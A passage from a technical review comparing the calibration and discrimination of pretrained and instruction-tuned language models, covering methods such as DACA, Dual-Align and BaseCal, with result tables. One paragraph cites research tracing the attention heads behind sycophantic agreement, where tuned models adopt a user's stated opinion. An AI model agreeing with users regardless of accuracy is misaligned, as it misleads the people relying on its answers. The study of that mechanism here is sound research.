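| Gemma 3 4B | 50.4 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.1 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
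| Yi 1.5 6B | 38.3 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 24.9 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| Mean of all 12 | 31.9 | 6.65 | 5.07 |

SupportCal had a lower error than DACA for every model, but most of the improvement came from using any reasonable temperature. DACA removed 25 points of error on average and SupportCal removed another 1.6, a third of which was due to Gemma 3 4B. On MathQA, the mean error was 7.8% with DACA and 5.7% with SupportCal, and Yi 1.5 9B, one of the seven models, accounted for more than half of that difference.

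CAPE, a method that can change a model's answers, calibrated some models better than SupportCal did. It averages a model's predictions over different orders of the options, which reduces any preference for a particular letter or position. On MedMCQA, it gave Yi 1.5 34B an ECE of 4.6%, compared with 10.3% for SupportCal. On MathQA, it gave Llama 3 8B an ECE of 1.8%, compared with 6.1%. A preference for certain positions may therefore contribute to these models' miscalibration, and it could also cause disagreements unrelated to the content of the question.

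SupportCal's weights are the best available indication of how many disagreements are near-ties. The mean weight on MedMCQA was 0.37 for disagreements with a positive margin and 0.24 for those with a negative one, compared with 0.32 and 0.19 on MathQA. If the two factors in a weight of 0.37 were equal, each would be about 0.6. The pretrained model might then give its own choice a probability of 0.45 and the tuned model's choice 0.27, which is neither a near-tie nor a firm reversal. This estimate is rough because the other pretrained models can also lower the weight.

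The weights need those other models because the fraction is also high when the pretrained model is unsure among all the options. Linhan Luo and colleagues give examples in which weighting by the fraction alone did worse than DACA. For Yi 1.5 9B on MedMCQA, the ECE was 3.8% with the fraction alone, 2.7% with DACA and 2.3% with the full weights. Luo and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

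### Where the two versions diverge inside the network

The output probabilities show that an answer changed but not how the network arrived at the new one. Beier Luo and colleagues looked for the layer where the pretrained and tuned models diverge in their 2026 paper on Dual-Align, another label-free calibration method. A transformer updates its hidden state layer by layer, and normally only the last state is used to compute logits. Their analysis uses the logit lens, which multiplies the state at every layer by the model's output matrix. A softmax over the option letters then gives answer probabilities for each layer.

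The paper compared these probabilities for the pretrained and tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. In the early layers, the two versions barely differed on any question. When their final answers matched, the layers stayed close and only the confidence rose, which the paper calls confidence drift. When their answers differed, the two versions split sharply at an intermediate layer. The paper calls this process drift and interprets it as a change in how the model reaches its decision.

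Some of this pattern follows from how the analysis sorts the questions. If the final answers differ, the final probabilities must differ too, so the divergence has to appear at some layer. The abrupt change is the informative part, but the logit lens decodes intermediate states with a matrix trained for the last layer. That matrix may not be able to decode the answer from early states. The two models would then look alike in those layers even if they already differed, and the jump may mark the layer at which the difference becomes readable. The paper doesn't test the lens against another method, and it shows the layer comparison for only one pair of models.

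*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied why the same pair of models adopt a user's opinion, and measured the contribution of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. Seven of the ten most influential heads in the early group were the same before and after tuning, as were nine of the ten in the late group. The tuned model's ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect they had in the pretrained model (0.116 compared with 0.051). Tuning had mostly amplified an existing mechanism. If the same is true of exam questions, a changed answer need not involve a new way of reaching decisions. However, strengthening only some heads is still different from multiplying all the final logits by one number.

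Dual-Align turns the layer analysis into a calibration method. For each question, it finds the layer with the largest jump in divergence. It takes the logit of the model's chosen letter at that layer and each later one, then applies a softmax across those layers. The entropy of the result is low if one layer dominates and high if the logits are similar. The method then searches for a temperature that brings the tuned model's entropy close to the pretrained model's. It combines this with the KL divergence used in DACA and gives the entropy more weight on questions with a larger jump.

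By definition, the entropy is low when the chosen letter's logit differs greatly across the last three layers, yet Beier Luo and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that a model commits early and then stays rigidly confident. If the logit were 10 at each of these layers, the softmax would give every layer a third, which is the highest possible entropy. Logits of 5, 10 and 20 would give an entropy near zero, and dividing them by 10 would raise it to 0.91, out of a maximum of 1.10. Because the entropy depends heavily on the size of the logits, low values in tuned models may just be another symptom of overconfidence.

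Dual-Align still finds good temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, its ECE was 2.9%, close to the result with labels, compared with 7.8% for DACA and 10.8% without correction. Using only the KL divergence gave 10.3%. Finding the layer separately for each question seems to matter little, since starting from a fixed layer three quarters of the way through the network gave an ECE of 2.8%. The full method's ECE was 2.4% in that comparison but 2.9% for the same set-up elsewhere in the paper.

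The comparison with DACA is also unstable. On MedMCQA, the Dual-Align paper reports an ECE for Gemma 3 27B of 26.9% after DACA and 12.9% after Dual-Align. Linhan Luo and colleagues applied DACA to the same model and exam and got 3.9%. The prompts or the fitting procedure must have differed substantially, so the 14-point gap between DACA and Dual-Align can't be attributed to the layer analysis.

A low ECE from Dual-Align could not confirm that tuning changed the decision process. Dual-Align outputs a single temperature, and any other method that produced the same temperature would calibrate the model equally well. Evidence that the decision process changed has to come from the layer measurements, which are suggestive at best.

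### Recalibrated but not a sharpened copy

DACA's results on GPT-4o show most clearly why successful recalibration is little evidence of sharpening. Beier Luo and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4o, whose pretrained version is not public, using other companies' pretrained models as references. On MedMCQA, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 8.0% with Llama 3 8B, to 7.8% with Qwen2.5 7B and to 7.0% with Gemma 3 12B. GPT-4o is not a sharpened copy of any of these models. They work as references because their confidence is roughly right on the questions where they choose the same answer as GPT-4o, and a single temperature is enough to bring GPT-4o's confidence to that level.

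The same reasoning applies when a tuned model is compared with its own pretrained version. Adjusting Gemma 3 4B's probabilities with a single number removed most of its calibration error on MedMCQA, but the model still disagreed with its pretrained version on all the same questions.

An exact copy would also have no information about its answers that the pretrained model lacked. Tan and colleagues rely on the pretrained model in this way when they have it score the tuned model's answers, which lets them keep questions on which the two models disagree. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested such scores on five Qwen3 models and their pretrained versions. On every model and dataset, the pretrained model's confidence did worse than self-consistency, which measures how often repeated samples from the tuned model give the same answer.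 The tuned models' behaviour therefore seems to carry information about correctness that the pretrained models' scores lack. But these were reasoning models, so the result doesn't directly apply to the probability of an answer letter.

On questions where the two versions choose the same answer, tuning may still have done little more than sharpen the probabilities. A log-ratio plot of these questions alone could test this. Even a perfectly straight line in that plot would describe only these questions, which make up about 70% of MedMCQA for the median pair and little more than half of MathQA.

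## Whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones

A tuned model can change many of its answers and still be less confident in the doubtful ones. Its overconfidence is then easy to correct by rescaling the probabilities with some labelled questions. But if it gives 0.99 to right and wrong answers alike, rescaling only moves them all to the same new value. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is therefore a better test than calibration of whether tuning destroyed information.

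### How the Brier score divides

The Brier score contains both properties, and a formula separates them. Sort $n$ answers into groups $B_m$ with the same confidence, and let $a$ be the overall accuracy. Then

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) + \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-a\bigr)^2.$$

The first term depends only on accuracy. The second measures calibration, and rescaling can remove it. The third measures discrimination and is zero if every group is equally accurate. Replacing each confidence with a new value can merge groups but never split them, so it cannot increase the third term. With real models, the groups are bins, so the decomposition is only approximate.

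The table compares two invented tuned models that give the same answers to 100 two-option questions. They get 90% right on half of the questions and 60% right on the other half. The pretrained model's confidences on the two halves were 0.90 and 0.60. One tuned model sharpens these confidences by a power of 4, and the other gives every answer a confidence of 0.85.

| | Sharpened model | Flat model |
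|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each half | 1.00 and 0.84 | 0.85 and 0.85 |
| ECE | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| Accuracy term | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Calibration part (added) | 0.0326 | 0.0100 |
| Discrimination part (subtracted) | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.1976 | 0.1975 |
| Brier score at the best temperature | 0.1650 | 0.1875 |

The flat model has a lower ECE than the sharpened model and nearly the same Brier score, but only the sharpened model can recover the pretrained model's Brier score of 0.165.

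Recalibration can make a model give nearly the same confidence to every answer. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) applied Platt scaling, which passes each confidence through a fitted logistic curve, to the confidence that a Llama model stated in words. Every value ended up between 0.56 and 0.61. The ECE was only 0.021, but the AUROC was 0.481, slightly worse than chance. The AUROC had been about 0.51 beforehand, so recalibration lost little.

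Temperature scaling is less likely to affect how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones when questions have only two options. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) varied the temperature on yes/no questions about cause and effect, and found that ECE changed but AUROC hardly did.

### Fifteen chat models

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) ran one of the broadest tests of discrimination in tuned models. They evaluated 15 chat models, two from OpenAI and the rest open, on five multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and WinoGrande (working out whom or what an ambiguous sentence refers to). They used up to 6,000 questions from each benchmark and asked each in two wordings, which made more than 640,000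 prompts in all. The prompts contained no solved examples, but adding five gave similar results.

Plaut and colleagues compared two measures of confidence. The maximum softmax probability is the probability of the letter the model chose, computed over its whole vocabulary. The maximum logit is that letter's raw score before the softmax. The two measures can rank questions differently, because adding 5 to every logit on one question raises the maximum logit but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

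The table gives each model's accuracy and its AUROC for both measures. Each AUROC is the average of ten values, one for each combination of benchmark and wording, so a model could not score well just by being more confident on the easier benchmarks. OpenAI's interface does not return logits.

| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC, softmax probability | AUROC, raw logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.525 | 0.513 |
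| Falcon 40B | 43.8% | 0.593 | 0.548 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.4% | 0.569 | 0.557 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.1% | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| Llama 3.0 8B | 58.5% | 0.713 | 0.689 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 0.726 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.727 | 0.671 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.833 | 0.674 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 0.642 | 0.635 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.602 | 0.612 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1% | 0.597 | 0.655 |
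| Yi 6B | 53.0% | 0.666 | 0.605 |
| Yi 34B | 70.1% | 0.638 | 0.646 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.756 | – |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.842 | – |

Confidence predicted correctness statistically significantly better than chance in 233 of 280 tests, and in 197 of 200 when the Falcon and Llama 2 models were excluded. Softmax probabilities were better predictors than logits for 10 of the 13 open models. SOLAR was the clearest exception, which suggests that its logits contain some information about correctness that its probabilities do not.

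Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in more accurate models. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.81 for softmax probabilities and 0.87 for raw logits. Some correlation is to be expected, because no measure of confidence can tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Leaving out the three models with an accuracy below 50% lowers the softmax correlation to about 0.65. AUROC also depends on more than accuracy, since GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR were about equally accurate but had AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.597.

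Calibration error, by contrast, had no detectable link with accuracy (a correlation of −0.07). Most of the models gave probabilities above 0.95 to answers that were right only 60% of the time. The two Llama 3.1 models had much lower calibration error than their 3.0 predecessors, with similar accuracy and only slightly higher AUROC. So a change in training can greatly improve calibration while barely affecting discrimination.

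Lucky guesses may also explain a result that puzzled Plaut and colleagues. In an earlier version of their study, with 14 models, the average AUROC was only 0.579 on WinoGrande, compared with 0.666 to 0.719 on the other benchmarks. They noted that the models' accuracy of 59% was comparable to that on other benchmarks, so WinoGrande was not harder in general. But WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing alone gives 50%. Models that knew the answer to 19% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 59%, and about two thirds of their right answers would be lucky guesses.

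Plaut and colleagues expect discrimination, but not calibration, to keep improving as models become more capable. Newer results from a different test fit the prediction about discrimination. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.784 and 0.901 for six models specialised for decisions. The prediction about calibration is harder to judge from these figures. Among answers given a probability of at least 0.90, GPT-6 Luna Decisions was wrong 2.7% of the time and Solar Decide 10.8%.

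### What discrimination is worth without calibration

Plaut and colleagues also let the models decline to answer. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost $c$ points, and declining earned nothing. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - c(1-p)$ points on average, so answering is better than declining when $p$ is above $c/(1+c)$. For $c = 2$, a calibrated model should answer whenever its confidence is above two thirds. An overconfident model that followed this rule would decline too rarely.

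The researchers instead chose a separate threshold for each model, using only 20 labelled questions. At $c = 2$, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 2.5 to 27.9 points per 100 questions and Llama 3.1 8B's from −11.5 to 18.0. GPT-4o gained only 1.5 points, from 59.9, because it already made few mistakes. Choosing thresholds with 20 questions therefore made up for much of the missing calibration. Falcon 7B, whose AUROC was close to chance, improved from −111.8 to −5.7, which is still worse than declining every question.

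Plaut and colleagues conclude from these results, and from Kadavath and colleagues' work on pretrained models, that tuning distorts a model's information about its uncertainty but does not erase it. The table supports the claim that information survives, but it includes no pretrained models, so it cannot show whether some was lost. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B has an AUROC of 0.833, for example, but the pretrained model's could have been 0.83 or 0.90.

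Plaut and colleagues left out pretrained models because many do not reliably answer in the required format. They acknowledge that their experiments therefore do not determine the effect of tuning.

### Comparing a model before and after tuning

AUROC can fall after tuning without any loss of information, because the pretrained and tuned models give different answers. Suppose a pretrained model makes 20 mistakes with a confidence of 0.3 and 10 with a confidence of 0.9. If tuning corrects the first 20, only the high-confidence mistakes remain, and these are hard to tell from right answers. AUROC may then fall even though the model makes fewer mistakes.

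*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) compared pretrained and tuned versions of two code models, OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, counting a program as right if it passed its tests. Tuning could make the models more certain about failing programs without consistently improving how well their confidence separated right programs from wrong ones.

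They also recalibrated the tuned models. The probabilities then matched the pass rates much better, but predicted individual results little better than the benchmark's overall pass rate did. This is close to the flat model in the invented example, but it may be due more to the nature of code than to tuning. A single wrong comparison can make a program fail even if the model gave every token a high probability. The probability of an answer letter is much more directly related to whether the answer is right.

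Even when one measure of confidence has a low AUROC, another may do better. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested P(True) in a tuned model on TruthfulQA. The model judged 90% of its answers to be true, although only 42% were, and the AUROC was 0.427. But the entropy of the answers' token probabilities, which doesn't require asking the model a second question, had an AUROC of 0.599. On FreshQA, whose questions have answers that change over time, the AUROC was 0.399 for P(True) and 0.657 for entropy.

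### Scoring the tuned model's answers with the pretrained model

A cleaner comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes only the source of the confidence. Tan and colleagues do this in BaseCal, whose two variants both work without an answer key.

The first, BaseCal-ReEval, gives the pretrained model the question together with the tuned model's answer. The confidence is the average probability that the pretrained model assigns to the answer's tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, given the question $x$ and the tokens before each one:

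$$c = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} P_{\text{pretrained}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This requires running a second model for every answer. The other variant, BaseCal-Proj, avoids that by learning a linear map from the tuned model's last hidden state $h$ to the pretrained model's state for the same text. Training on up to 10,000 questions chooses a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that minimise the squared distance between $Wh + b$ and the pretrained state. For a new question, the tuned model writes its answer, and the pretrained model's output layer turns the mapped states into probabilities. The confidence is the average of these probabilities over the answer's tokens.

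Each cell of the table gives the ECE for the tuned model's own probabilities, followed by the values for ReEval and Proj.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Olmo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 → 0.031 / 0.039 | 0.341 → 0.112 / 0.139 | 0.212 → 0.027 / 0.031 |
| MMLU | 0.107 → 0.038 / 0.034 | 0.257 → 0.039 / 0.089 | 0.247 → 0.047 / 0.053 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 → 0.187 / 0.209 | 0.449 → 0.198 / 0.179 | 0.364 → 0.159 / 0.197 |
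| Natural Questions | 0.453 → 0.246 / 0.249 | 0.556 → 0.316 / 0.338 | 0.440 → 0.230 / 0.271 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 → 0.296 / 0.313 | 0.601 → 0.322 / 0.409 | 0.446 → 0.213 / 0.239 |

Both variants work well on TriviaQA and MMLU, at least for Llama and Olmo. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, the remaining errors are between 0.21 and 0.41, which is larger than the uncorrected errors of many tuned models on MMLU.

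The averaging may be part of the problem. If a model gives the first token of a wrong name a probability of 0.30 and the second 0.99, the average is 0.65, but the probability of the whole name is only 0.30. SQuAD has an additional problem because its questions are about particular passages that the prompt did not include.

The Brier scores are more informative about lost information. Every method scores the same answers, so the accuracy term is identical, and once the calibration part is small, any difference that remains reflects discrimination. On TriviaQA, the scores are very similar:

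| Source of confidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Olmo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, temperature fitted with labels | 0.170 | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| Pretrained model (ReEval) | 0.172 | 0.179 | 0.195 |
| Linear map (Proj) | 0.185 | 0.192 | 0.197 |

For Llama and Olmo, the pretrained model's scores separated the tuned model's right and wrong answers no better than the tuned model's own rescaled probabilities did. For Qwen, the pretrained model's scores were slightly better. Tuning therefore seems to have reduced discrimination little or not at all on these questions.

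The poor results on Natural Questions also seem to come from confidence being at the wrong overall level. For Llama, ReEval's Brier score was 0.235, which is 0.061 higher than the 0.174 for the temperature fitted with labels. The calibration part of the Brier score is at least the square of the ECE, and the ECE of 0.246 squared is also about 0.061. Miscalibration alone can therefore explain the difference, without any loss of discrimination.

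On MMLU, by contrast, the pretrained models' probabilities had lower Brier scores than the tuned models' own probabilities rescaled with DACA: 0.147 against 0.180 for Llama, 0.147 against 0.162 for Qwen, and 0.172 against 0.190 for Olmo. The temperature fitted with labels did worse still, but probably because of how Tan and colleagues fitted it. ECE was no higher than about 0.07 with any of these methods, so miscalibration is unlikely to explain all of the gap. The pretrained models' probabilities also appear to separate right answers from wrong ones better.

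This could mean that tuning destroyed some information about which exam answers are right. But ReEval also has the advantage of combining both versions. If the pretrained model ranks B highest and the tuned model has answered C, the pretrained model gives C a low probability. The score therefore partly reflects whether the two versions agree, and agreement is a sign that an answer is right. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing AUROCs only on questions where both versions choose the same answer.

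### What the linear map shows

For a new question, the linear map receives only the tuned model's hidden state, so its success shows that this state still contains much of the information needed to approximate the pretrained model's confidence. Tan and colleagues likewise conclude that tuning does not entirely remove the information needed for calibration.

The approximation also works on questions from other datasets. A map trained on one of the four sets of factual questions and tested on the others gave, on average, the same ECE as a map trained on the test dataset itself. This result is less impressive for Natural Questions and SQuAD, where the error was large with either map. Further training did not make the map less effective. With the map, Olmo 2's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.058 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.027 after DPO and 0.031 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

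A map is a much more flexible correction than a temperature, though. For Llama 3.1 8B, $W$ alone has about 17 million parameters, which are trained with the pretrained model's states as targets. Building the map therefore requires access to the pretrained model as well as the tuned one.

Part of the map's effect may also be an average correction that is the same for every question. The output layer is linear, so $b$ adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. On a multiple-choice exam, that could remove a preference for the letter A, which can improve discrimination as well as calibration. The length of the state also matters, since doubling it doubles the logits, as a temperature of 0.5 would. When Tan and colleagues trained the map to match only the direction of the pretrained state, Llama's ECE rose from 0.039 to 0.61 on TriviaQA but fell to 0.022 on MMLU. Training only $b$ and a single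 scaling factor would show how much of the improvement comes from such general corrections.

Tan and colleagues also tested having the model decline to answer when its confidence was below a threshold. At every threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, the remaining answers were more accurate when the map supplied the confidence than when the tuned model did. But an overconfident model lets more answers through at the same threshold, including more doubtful ones, so lowering all of its confidences would produce the same advantage. A fair comparison would let both methods answer the same number of questions.

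Even if the map succeeds mostly by using information about individual questions, that information is in the hidden state and may not affect the probabilities that users see. Similarly, Rathnasuriya and Yang found that code models' hidden states differed between passing and failing programs in ways that the models' token confidence did not reflect.
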